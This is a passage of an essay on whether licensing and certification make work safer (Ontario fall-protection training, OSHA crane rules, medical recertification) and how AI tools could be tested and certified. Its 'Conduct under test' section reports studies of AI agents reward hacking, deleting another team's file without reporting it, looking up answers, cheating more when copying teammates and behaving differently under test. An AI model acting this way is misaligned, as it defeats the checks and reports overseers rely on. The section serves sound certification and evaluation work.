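The sponsor matters more for *Impact of licensing red tape on worker safety* (2018), which comes from the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, the conservative group that also produced the $1.93 billion estimate. The group compared state injury rates for ambulance technicians and security guards with the training hours, fees, exams and minimum ages that each state required. It found no significant relationship and concluded that the requirements "have no effect on worker safety". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because states with more dangerous streets might have both stricter rules and more injuries, which would hide a benefit. Like the study on electricians, this one also counts only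 injuries to workers, although the main point of training ambulance technicians is to keep patients alive.

The Obama White House, which had no general objection to regulation, published a broader review in 2015. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* looked at 12 studies of quality and found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two. It cautioned that quality is hard to measure and that the studies covered particular occupations. Even so, anyone who proposes a licence should expect to have to show that it will work.

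Licensing midwives seems to have worked. American states began to license them at different times in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues, 2020) uses those differences to compare places before and after licensing, and estimates that it cut maternal deaths by about 7%. Many midwives of the time had no formal training, and infection killed many mothers, so a law that made midwives learn basic hygiene could save lives. By contrast, most electricians in 1992 already worked under some kind of licence, and the new laws often just added a requirement or moved control from the city to the state. The midwife study also measured harm to the people the licence was supposed to protect.

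### A day's training for work at heights

Better evidence on workplace injuries comes from the Canadian province of Ontario. On 24 December 2009, a suspended platform collapsed there and four construction workers fell 30 metres to their deaths. An expert panel then put compulsory training for work at heights at the top of its recommendations.

Ontario had required training since 2001 but had not said what it should involve. The training was often brief and did not always include practice with equipment, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *IWH evaluation of the effectiveness of the Ontario working-at-heights training standard* (2023). From 2015, construction workers who used fall protection had to take at least three hours of theory and three and a half of practice, in classes of no more than 12. They also had to pass a knowledge test and demonstrate their skills. Only approved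 organisations could teach the course, and workers with earlier training had until October 2017 to take it. The 2015 rules therefore changed the standard of the training, which makes the Ontario case unusually relevant to certification.

Robson, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Ontario mandatory working-at-heights training requirement in construction, 2012-2019*, compared injury claims from the three years before the new standard with those from 2017 to 2019. They separated the falls that the course was meant to prevent, such as those from ladders, roofs and scaffolding, from falls on stairs or level ground. They also looked at other sudden injuries and at the rest of Canada:

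| Construction injuries causing time off work | Ontario | Nine other provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Falls that the course targeted | Down 19% | Down 6% |
| Other falls | Up 12% | Up 4% |
| Other sudden injuries | No change | Down 4% |

The comparisons address other explanations for the decline. If Ontario's builders had become less busy, or its insurer had started rejecting more claims, other injuries should have declined too. If ladders and harnesses had improved everywhere, the other provinces should have done as well as Ontario.

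Ontario's rate of targeted falls dropped to 81% of its earlier level. If Ontario had followed the other provinces, the rate would have dropped to 94%, which suggests the effect was a reduction of roughly 14% (0.81 ÷ 0.94 = 0.86). Adjusting also for the faster rise in Ontario's other falls raises the estimate to about 20%. This second adjustment is fair if something was making all falls more common in Ontario, but it would exaggerate the benefit if clerks had begun to record some falls from ladders as ordinary falls.

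The Institute for Work & Health's *Ontario’s working-at-heights training led to safer practices, reduced injury claims rates* (2019) gives earlier results, for 2017 alone, in which the smallest firms benefited most. Among firms with fewer than five full-time workers, targeted falls dropped by 37%, compared with 4% for other falls and 22% for other sudden injuries. In firms with 50 or more, targeted falls dropped by 12%, hardly more than other falls and injuries did. Large firms may well have been training people properly already, and if so the new standard had little to add.

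The study can't separate the effect of the course itself from the effects of other changes that came with it. About 40% of the employers whose workers took it said they had bought new fall protection equipment as a result, and 37% had changed their safety plans. The test's contribution is also unknown, because everyone who took the test also took the course. The deaths that led to the new standard may also have made builders more careful.

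In surveys, the workers reported safer behaviour in 10 of 12 practices, such as inspecting their equipment. The two that didn't improve much both prevent falls: using guardrails instead of a harness that catches a falling worker, and using a line too short to let anyone reach the edge. Employers often decide whether a site has guardrails, which limited what a better-trained worker could do.

Almost 300 of the workers retook the knowledge test two years later, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Safer work practices, lower injury rates maintained two years after Ontario’s working-at-heights* (2023). The average score had risen from 6.8 out of 10 before the course to 9.5 just after it, then fallen to 7.5, but the workers said they were still following the safer practices. They had mostly forgotten regulations and policy and remembered things they used, such as which ladder to choose.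 The workers reported their own behaviour, but the lower injury rate makes their reports easier to believe.

The institute estimates that the course prevented about 320 injuries in three years, assuming it caused the whole 19% reduction. Roughly 330,000 construction workers had taken the course by the 2017 deadline, so it took about 1,000 training days to prevent each injury over that period. That is a lot of training, though the benefit may last longer than three years and the figure leaves out any deaths prevented. Lynda Robson, who led the research, thinks Ontario has achieved about as much as it can through this training alone.

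### The crane operator's certificate

American construction firms used to decide for themselves whether a crane operator was competent. Federal rules required operators to be "qualified by training or experience", but not to pass a test. Cranes remained a significant cause of deaths, and in 2003 OSHA set up a committee to negotiate a new rule. Its members included employers, crane makers, unions, insurers and a training and testing organisation. They agreed that the general duty on employers had not worked, and that safety would not improve much unless accredited outside bodies tested operators. The testing organisation was helping to write a rule that made its own tests compulsory, though some of the firms that would have to pay for them also took part.

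In 2010, OSHA adopted a rule requiring crane operators to be certified by November 2014. Operators would have to pass a written and a practical test, and an outside body would issue a certificate stating the type of crane and its lifting capacity. At the deadline, the certificate would replace the employer's own duty to ensure that operators were competent.

Many people in the industry called this a step backwards. OSHA postponed the deadline, eventually to 2018, and held more than 40 site visits, calls and meetings to find out what employers actually did. Employers valued the certificate, but they said they would not let someone run a crane on that basis alone, and some compared it to a learner's permit.

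In the practical test for crane operators, candidates raise and lower a load and guide it through a course. The union that represents crane operators pointed out that candidates don't have to judge the wind, work near power lines, lift people, or move a load they can't see. No test site could affordably recreate every situation on a building site.

Certifiers also could not write an exam for every model of crane. Haag Engineering, which had investigated more than 500 crane accidents, estimated that covering the existing models alone would take decades. New models came out every year, and each would have to stand idle until its exam was ready. Haag recommended certifying operators for each type of crane, after which the employer would train and assess them on the particular model. The Deep South operator had needed that training and assessment, because the controls of the crane that collapsed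 were very different from those he knew.

In 2018 OSHA made the employer's duty permanent and much more specific. Its *Operator training, certification, and evaluation* requires the employer to watch each crane operator demonstrate the skills the machine demands, including the use of its safety devices and software, in the configuration the operator will use. The operator must also show they can do the lifts the job involves. A suitably experienced evaluator must sign a record naming the make, model and configuration. The employer may then let the operator use other cranes only if they don't require substantially different skills. Under the rule, a certificate also "cannot, by itself, cause a person to be qualified".

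Most employers already did these evaluations, so OSHA estimated that requiring them would cost only an extra $1.6 million a year for about 117,000 operators, or $14 each. OSHA also dropped the requirement to certify operators by crane capacity, after asking for evidence that such tests made work safer and receiving none. One employer had complained that an operator who had passed the test for cranes of up to 21 tons needed a completely different exam to use a 23-ton crane. Dropping the requirement saved the industry an estimated $26 million.

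The new system still relies on employers to evaluate their own operators, and a contractor with an idle crane has a reason to be lenient. OSHA asked whether independent evaluators should do this instead. The one reply it cites was that they might not be available and would be no better than the employer. British Columbia has a public system that records operators' certificates and experience, but OSHA thought such a system would be impractical for the whole United States.

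It is hard to tell whether the certificate has saved lives. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, found that crane deaths in construction averaged 36 a year from 1997 to 2010 and about 17 a year after that. But deaths were already falling by about 4% a year, and if that trend had continued, the later average would have been about 20, or about three more than the actual figure. The council's researchers found no statistically significant change after either the 2010 or the 2018 rule. OSHA had expected the 2010 rule as a whole to prevent 22 deaths a year, according to its summary of the rule, *Cranes and Derricks in Construction*.

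Certificates may still have been useful. Voluntary certification had been spreading since 1996, and at least 15 states had their own requirements before the federal rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Safety in the Construction Industry*, so certification may account for some of the earlier decline. The council also reports much larger effects elsewhere, including an 80% fall in crane deaths in California in the three years after certification became compulsory. But crane deaths were also falling nationally, and a before-and-after figure can't show how much of California's drop came from certification.

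The foundation linked to NCCCO, the certifier, paid for the council's study, according to the National Safety Council's *NSC, NCCCO Foundation Release Report on Role of Certification in Crane Safety* (2026). The study's failure to find a clear effect is more credible because the sponsor presumably hoped for one. The funding also makes the accompanying survey less persuasive. Ninety-one per cent of respondents said that working with certified people makes sites safer, but the survey went largely to holders of NCCCO certificates.

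### Which features seem to matter

Training for a specific hazard has the best support. Ontario's course taught workers how to avoid falls, while an electrician's licence covers a whole trade. Dyreborg and colleagues likewise found that the less effective programmes often used general safety training to try to prevent all injuries. They also concluded that training does not work without other measures. In Ontario, many employers bought equipment and changed their plans at the same time as the training.

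Enforcement also seems to help. Dyreborg and colleagues found that its effects were small but more consistent than those of legislation, and even a small effect matters if it reaches a whole industry. Ontario's rule was easy to enforce because compliance depended only on whether a worker had taken an approved course. Among construction employers with six or more employees, 92% met the deadline.

The case for assessing people on site is sensible, but it rests on accident reports and employers' experience. Nobody seems to have compared firms that assess their operators carefully with firms that only fill in the form. OHS Canada's *Ontario putting focus on falls from heights, struck-bys on construction sites* describes a similar requirement in Ontario, where workers must have training for the particular site as well as the standard course.

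Simply adding requirements has much less support. The electrician study provides no evidence that a law with four of the five requirements protects electricians better than one with two, and nobody could show that testing crane operators by capacity did any good. Fees and long courses unrelated to the danger are even harder to defend as safety measures.

Changing the equipment or the workplace works better than any of this. Dyreborg and colleagues found the largest effects from engineering controls, especially those that work without anyone deciding to use them. For example, a guardrail protects a tired roofer who forgets to clip on a harness.

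### What carries over to AI

The evidence on engineering controls favours certifying AI as equipment when the certificate requires a fixed limit on what the machine can do. The cut-out on a refuse truck's bin lift works whether or not the crew are paying attention. An advisory tool is more like a safety harness, which people have to remember to use.

Certifiers could not write a new exam for every crane, and AI models appear and change much faster than cranes do. A realistic approach would be for certifiers to test each type of tool in general and for employers to check the actual version and settings where they use it. If a certificate replaced the employer's duty to check the tool, as OSHA nearly allowed for crane operators in 2014, employers would have less reason to notice that the tool was wrong for their site. Lawmakers should therefore keep that duty in place.

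Certificates seem to help most where there was no real standard before, as with early midwives and the smallest building firms in Ontario. Many of the language models that now draft safety documents have had no outside check, so even a modest one could do a lot of good. A driverless forklift already has to meet machinery rules, so an extra licence might achieve as little as an extra requirement did for electricians.

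The sceptics' economic argument applies differently to AI. Licences make human work expensive by limiting the number of workers, but a single approved program can serve every hospital in the country. The cost of approval would instead limit the number of developers, and those that won approval could charge more. Regulators could reduce this effect by keeping tests short, tying them to specific hazards and dropping any that proved useless, as OSHA did with lifting capacity.

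Other parts of the human record depend on how people learn. Ontario's course worked at least partly by teaching, and its effects on behaviour outlasted much of what workers had learned for the test. An AI model learns nothing from taking an exam, so a test can protect people only if it finds the faults that matter and then either keeps bad tools out of use or makes developers fix them.

People also keep learning after they qualify. Employers of crane operators can accept a fairly basic exam because new operators start with easier lifts, watch experienced colleagues and remember near misses. A model that its developer has frozen will keep making the same mistakes. Its test therefore has to cover more of the job than a beginner's exam does, or the regulator has to limit it to fewer tasks.

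## Whether a test can show that an AI tool is competent

An examination covers only a small part of a job. A candidate crane operator guides a load around a course, and the certifier infers from this how they will handle thousands of other lifts. The inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The same inference may not hold for an AI tool, even though it can outscore most candidates on a human examination.

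### Why examinations work for people

People who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who can calculate how far a roofer will fall before a harness stops them can almost certainly read the harness label, and would probably notice a frayed strap. People learn difficult skills by building on easier ones, so a right answer to a hard question is evidence about many questions the examiner never asked. People who do well on one sample of questions about a subject also tend to do well on another, so examiners can set a different paper each year.

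Examiners also don't test what they can take for granted in an adult. A forklift test, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a pedestrian who walks behind a pallet is still there.

A language model learns mostly from text, and it can have combinations of skills that people hardly ever have. *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023) found that an early GPT model could pass about 39% of a broad range of professional certifications, which included sommelier exams. The same score on a sommelier exam is evidence of different abilities in a person and a language model, because a person who passes has usually tasted a lot of wine and the model has only read about it.

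### The argument against giving AI human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, turn this worry into a formal argument. They start from the premise that a good test is a measuring instrument, which takes more than a set of questions. Its designers begin with a theory of some trait, write questions that should reflect it, and try them on a sample of the people they want to measure. They keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. In the simplest model, a candidate's score on question *i* is

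*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the candidate's underlying ability, *αᵢ* is a baseline for the question, and *εᵢ* is noise. The important term is *λᵢ*, which measures how strongly the answer reflects the ability. Test designers estimate it from people's answers.

The next premise is that these estimates hold only for the population that supplied the answers. For example, the SAT, an American university entrance test, is for older adolescents, and nobody would use it to assess a small child. To use a test on a new group, designers must show that it has measurement invariance, meaning that two candidates with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to.

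Designers calibrated human tests for a population that doesn't include language models, and invariance can fail for these models in two ways. A question may reflect the ability less strongly in a model than in a person, for instance because the model has memorised similar questions. Or the ability may not exist in the model in the same form. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

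Some researchers have concluded that a model's score on a human test doesn't justify the inference that examiners would draw from a person's score. They warn of "false certification", in which a model's success on the bar exam encourages lawyers to trust it too much. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up.

The argument is most convincing for traits such as personality, which are also the traits the evidence covers. Earlier work by Sühr found that models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary together as people's do. Professional examinations are partly different, because their questions have right answers that matter in themselves.

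The best reply is that a certifier can use an examination without assuming that people and models share a trait. If a tool's job is to answer questions about how deep a trench can be before its walls need support, examination questions about trench depth are a sample of the job. A low score would also be a good reason to reject the tool. If models with higher scores consistently made fewer mistakes at work, a certifier could rely on the examination without knowing why it worked. This is consistent with Sühr and colleagues' argument, since they object to using human tests on AI without checking that the tests are valid for it.

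The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has defended AI benchmarks. When researchers build a new version of a benchmark, the models' scores often change but their ranking stays much the same, at least among models trained on the same data. A ranking could help a buyer choose between two such tools, but a certifier needs a pass mark, and absolute scores carry over less well than rankings to a new version of the test. This is a difficulty for Bergman's proposal that medical AI should match the median human candidate, because the median was chosen for what it shows about people.

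Whether an examination score predicts a tool's performance at work is therefore something that researchers have to find out by experiment.

### An AI that passed the safety professionals' examination

Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, tested two OpenAI models on 385 multiple-choice questions for three certificates of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals. The questions came from the board's own bank and a commercial practice app. The researchers chose these non-public sources so that the models would not have seen the questions in training. However, the app adapts its questions from a published study guide.

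The examination's pass mark is about 60%. GPT-3.5 averaged 73.8% and GPT-4o averaged 84.6%. Changing the instructions and the answer format moved GPT-3.5's score between 64% and 78% and GPT-4o's between 81% and 89%, so both models passed even at their lowest scores. When the models took the examination five times, their averages hardly changed.

Both models are now old. There seems to be no published rerun on current ones, which would almost certainly score higher.

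The average hid weaknesses in science and mathematics, and in emergency response and fire prevention. The questions were evenly divided among seven areas, so a candidate who got 70% in six of them could pass while scoring zero in the seventh. Examiners seldom need to worry about this with people, because someone who knows six areas of safety well will know something about the seventh. For an AI tool, a certifier should set a pass mark for each area.

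Sammour and colleagues also examined 42 answers to the questions on which the models did worst. In one, the model correctly calculated an index of how risky a load is to lift, then decided that its answer was not among the options. In another, it had to work out how far a worker would fall when the anchor point was above the harness. It recalled the right terms but gave the answer for a more common arrangement, in which the anchor is level with the harness. Some answers cited OSHA standards that don't exist.

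Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a person who can do the lifting calculation will nearly always pick the right option afterwards, so an examiner would never think to test the two steps separately.

Sammour and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions also can't show how well a model applies its knowledge in practice. A question supplies the relevant facts and four possible answers, but on a building site someone has to notice the facts first and decide which to tell the model.

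### When members of the public use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much difference the user makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these situations, name the conditions they had considered, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

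| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with and without a language model chose the right course of action about equally often. Those without one did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

The three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models typically offered about two possible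 conditions, and only about a third of all their suggestions were correct.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all about conditions in the ten scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

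Simulated patients were no substitute for real ones. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than people did. Its performance on a scenario also didn't predict how well people would do. This matters for certification because simulated patients cost so little that certifiers will be tempted to use them.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in the autumn of 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users or just widen the gap between their medical knowledge and what users get from them.

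A model that interviewed its users well might close much of that gap. Licensing questions supply the patient's history, so they don't test this skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) treats interviewing as a skill to test separately, by checking whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

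These results show that a tool's competence depends partly on who is using it. The same model might be competent to comment on a doctor's written case notes but not to advise a frightened patient. In construction, a tool might write excellent risk assessments from a surveyor's full description of a site and poor ones for a builder who types "replacing gutters, two-storey house" and forgets to mention the power line. A certificate based only on tests with the surveyor's descriptions would not show that the tool is competent when the builder uses it.

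### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a certifier does try a tool on real work with real users, and it makes no serious mistakes. The value of this record depends on the number of cases. As with the refuse-truck detector, *n* independent cases without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. (For a small failure rate *p*, the chance of such a record is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 5%.)

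| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Failures that this rate would cause in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the record isn't enough to establish that. In their first stages, Utah's pilots loosen supervision after 100 to 500 patients, so even a perfect record at that point would be compatible with hundreds of failures once the tool was widely used. A single failure in 250 cases would raise the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

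The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the trial. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and the tool failed with none of them, that only rules out a failure rate above about 26% for patients on blood thinners. The result also depends on reviewers recognising failures. If they miss half, the measured failure rate will be half the actual rate.

Most certifiers could not get 30,000 cases reviewed, but they can review far fewer if they deliberately collect dangerous ones. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an emergency that the tool must not miss. A random sample of 500 patients would have a 61% chance of including no emergencies. If the certifier tests the tool on 100 real emergencies and it catches them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3%. With one emergency per 1,000 patients, the tool would miss at most about three emergencies per 100,000 patients. The certifier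 would need 100,000 randomly chosen patients to show the same thing.

This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. A certifier still needs an ordinary random sample to discover the others.

### One model at a thousand sites

No board asks a doctor or a forklift driver for 30,000 error-free cases, so supporters of AI could reasonably call it a double standard to demand them of software. The difference is partly justified because examiners already know a lot about people in general, and because software errors spread differently from human ones.

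If 1,000 safety advisers each independently get a certain kind of case wrong 1% of the time, and each faces one such case, they will make about 10 errors in total. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the total will usually be between 4 and 16. The chance that all 1,000 get it wrong is effectively zero.

If one AI model is given the same case at 1,000 sites and answers identically each time, it makes either no errors or 1,000. If the model gets 1% of such cases wrong, the long-run average is 10 errors per 1,000 uses, but the standard deviation is about 100. A health service that can cope with 10 mistaken prescriptions scattered across the country might not cope with 1,000 in the same week.

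Real people and models are both less extreme. Advisers who took the same course may share its mistakes, and the sites will seldom have exactly the same case. If the errors at any two sites have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation in this example from about 3 to about 32.

How closely the copies agree depends on the tool and how people use it. When Sammour and colleagues set their models to minimise randomness, the models answered repeated questions very consistently, including questions they usually got wrong. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Such variation makes simultaneous failure less likely,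 but a model can then pass a test case and still give bad advice to a patient with the same condition.

A certifier who runs one case 1,000 times learns how consistent the tool is, but very little about how it handles other cases, so the *n* in the 3/*n* rule has to count different cases. A regulator has good reason to set a lower permitted error rate for a widely used model than for an individual professional. One benefit of concentrated errors is that 1,000 identical mistakes are easier to notice than ten unrelated ones, if someone collects the reports.

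### Conduct under test

Regulators judge people's honesty as well as their skill. The NRC looks at a reactor operator's past violations, and medical boards can discipline doctors who falsify records. The nearest AI equivalent of dishonesty is reward hacking, in which an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) satisfies the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent clearing a backlog of crane inspections might mark them all as done, leaving the cranes uninspected whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

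The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

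OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. A certifier would have to name the exact model, since approval for "Gemini 4" would cover two models that cheat at quite different rates. These rates were measured in Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent might cheat more or less often when scheduling maintenance or checking prescriptions.

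Cheating can also spoil a test of skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted a set of computer-security challenges. On average they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, although some models cheated more when told not to.

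*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, an article in The Next Web, reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took forbidden shortcuts. When researchers asked about the behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute used another language model to find the cheating, and it treats its figures as minimums because that monitor may have missed some. A certifier can't rely on a tool's account of what it did, so a human examiner or a well-tested monitor has to read the record of its actions.

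An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% went on to cheat, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When agents instead saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. Many workers have also passed a test and then picked up bad habits from colleagues. If a company plans to use several agents together, a certifier should test them together.

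A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as learner drivers do. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

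Certifiers can make it harder for a tool to recognise a test by using real records and ordinary instructions. They can also compare how the tool behaves in the examination and in service, and investigate if it behaves noticeably better in the examination. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes planting opportunities to cheat that a program can reliably detect if an agent takes them. A safety examination could do the same, for instance by making it possible for an agent to mark an inspection complete without the required photograph.

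### What a fit test would contain

A test of an AI tool should start with the task that the certificate will cover. For a tool that drafts construction risk assessments, the certifier would give it real jobs for which experienced advisers had already listed the serious hazards. The main result would be the proportion of those hazards that the tool missed, calculated separately for each type, such as falls, electricity and excavation. A written examination could come first, as a cheap way to reject tools that can't answer questions on the subject. A crane operator's certificate serves the same purpose, and employers supplement it by watching the operator do the actual lifts.

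Real users should operate the tool in the test, including hurried and inexperienced ones if they will use it at work. The certifier would score the document the user approves, since workers will rely on that document. A comparison group should do the same jobs without the tool. If the study by Bean and colleagues had lacked such a group, it would have shown that people do badly with language models, but not that they could name medical conditions better without them.

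User trials need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have added to the cost. A trial with qualified safety advisers would cost far more per person, but the developer would pay for it once, and any employer with similar users and sites could use the result.

The certifier should include some rare or difficult cases, such as ones with an unusual chemical, a blurred photograph, a site plan that contradicts the written description, or a request missing the most important fact. In some of these cases the right response is to ask a question or hand the job to a person. The certifier should also count unnecessary referrals, because otherwise a developer could pass by making a tool that refers every case to a person.

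The tool must also not have seen the cases before. *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of whether language models are ready to help with chemical emergencies, includes 865 questions from public quizzes that come with answers. A developer may have trained its model on such questions, perhaps unknowingly, and an agent with internet access can look up the answers during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the real setting. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason, and a certifier would need to do the same.

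Even a test with private cases becomes less reliable if developers can keep retaking it. Suppose each version of a poor tool has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who submitted 20 slightly different versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A certifier could require developers to explain what has changed before they try again, as the NRC does with reactor operators who fail. It could also limit the number of attempts and use new cases each time.

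## When a certificate should have to be renewed

A test measures a candidate's competence on the day it is taken. Certifiers retest people because skills fade without use and knowledge becomes outdated as rules and equipment change. NCCCO (2018), which certifies American crane operators, gives both reasons for requiring them to recertify every five years. Resuscitation certificates typically last two years. For a long time, American specialists in internal medicine had to renew their certificates every ten years.

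### How fast people lose skills

At a cancer hospital in Jordan, 265 nurses took a course in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and all of them passed a practical test straight afterwards. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026) retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months. Of those retested after one month, 83% of the critical care nurses and 74% of the others needed remedial training. At six months, the figures were 83% and 91%. Missing any one required step meant failing, so many of these nurses could probably still have given useful CPR, but they had all met the same standard just after the course.

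Employees who give first aid at work don't seem to do much better. In *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace*, Anderson, Gaetz and Masse (2011) tested 257 of them around Vancouver on a choking manikin in a wheelchair. They concluded that some skills deteriorate from about 30 days after training, although the certificates lasted two years. But the share who opened the airway correctly was 62% among people trained in the past month, stayed between 53% and 72% for groups trained up to 18 months earlier, and was 36% or lower after that. The groups were small, and each person took the test only once, so some of the differences may reflect who was in each group.

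Forgetting doesn't explain all of the failures. Even among people trained in the past month, only 14% placed their hands correctly for abdominal thrusts, perhaps because the wheelchair confused them. More frequent renewal won't help people who never learned the skill unless the course changes too.

How quickly people lose a skill depends on the task and on their experience. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In one comparison, experienced surgeons kept most of what they had learned about keyhole surgery for 18 months, while novices fell back to their starting level.

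These periods are much shorter than the usual two to five years between renewals, but the studies mostly concern skills that people seldom use. A crane operator lifts loads every day and is unlikely to forget how, but may never have had to deal with a crane that touched a power line. It would make sense to practise rare emergencies often and briefly, and to test everyday work at longer intervals. In an American Heart Association programme, hospital staff demonstrate CPR on a manikin every 90 days, and Anderson and colleagues suggest refreshers at about the same interval for workplace first aid.

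Nobody has found the right interval for a whole profession. Main and Anderson found no consensus on how long an absence from work should trigger a new assessment. In a companion review, *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (2023), they also found no evidence favouring any particular length for a continuing education cycle.

### What recertification achieves

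The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) used to certify doctors for life. It offered voluntary recertification, but fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took it up, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. Certificates issued from 1990 onward expired after ten years. Doctors certified earlier kept theirs for life, which created a natural experiment.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, studied 956 general internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, and 974 at nearly the same career stage who were certified in 1989 and exempt. The researchers compared, before and after the 2001 deadline, hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented among about 154,000 of these doctors' older patients.

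Avoidable admissions rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from about 37 or 38 per 1,000 patients a year to about 61 or 62. The estimated effect of recertification was 0.1 extra admissions per 1,000, with a margin of error from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more, which rules out a reduction of more than about 3%. Costs grew by $167 less per patient a year in the group that had to recertify, or about 2.5% of the average cost. Those doctors may have ordered fewer useless tests, but costs alone can't show whether the care they left out was useless.

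Another well-known study is much more favorable to periodic examinations. Researchers followed almost 48,000 general internists and found that those who had not passed the recertification exam within ten years were later about twice as likely to be disciplined by a state medical board. Discipline was also rarer among doctors with higher scores. All of the researchers worked for ABIM, which runs the exam, as they disclosed in an interview, *Physicians Passage of MOC Exam Linked to Fewer State Disciplinary Actions*.

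The study can't show that the exam made anyone a better doctor. Doctors who skip or fail it may already be less knowledgeable, more overworked or in worse health, and any of these could lead to discipline later. The researchers adjusted for how professional each doctor had seemed during training, and the result hardly changed, so carelessness already visible then is not the whole explanation. They could not adjust for what happened to the doctors in the decade or more after training.

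Data on anaesthetists show how misleading such a comparison can be. Their American board also introduced ten-year certificates, in 2000. Those who failed to complete the renewal requirements on time were disciplined at more than four times the rate of those who did. But anaesthetists certified just after the change were not disciplined significantly less often than those certified just before it, who were exempt from renewal. The margin of error doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but the requirement seems to have been better at identifying doctors at risk of discipline than at reducing their number.

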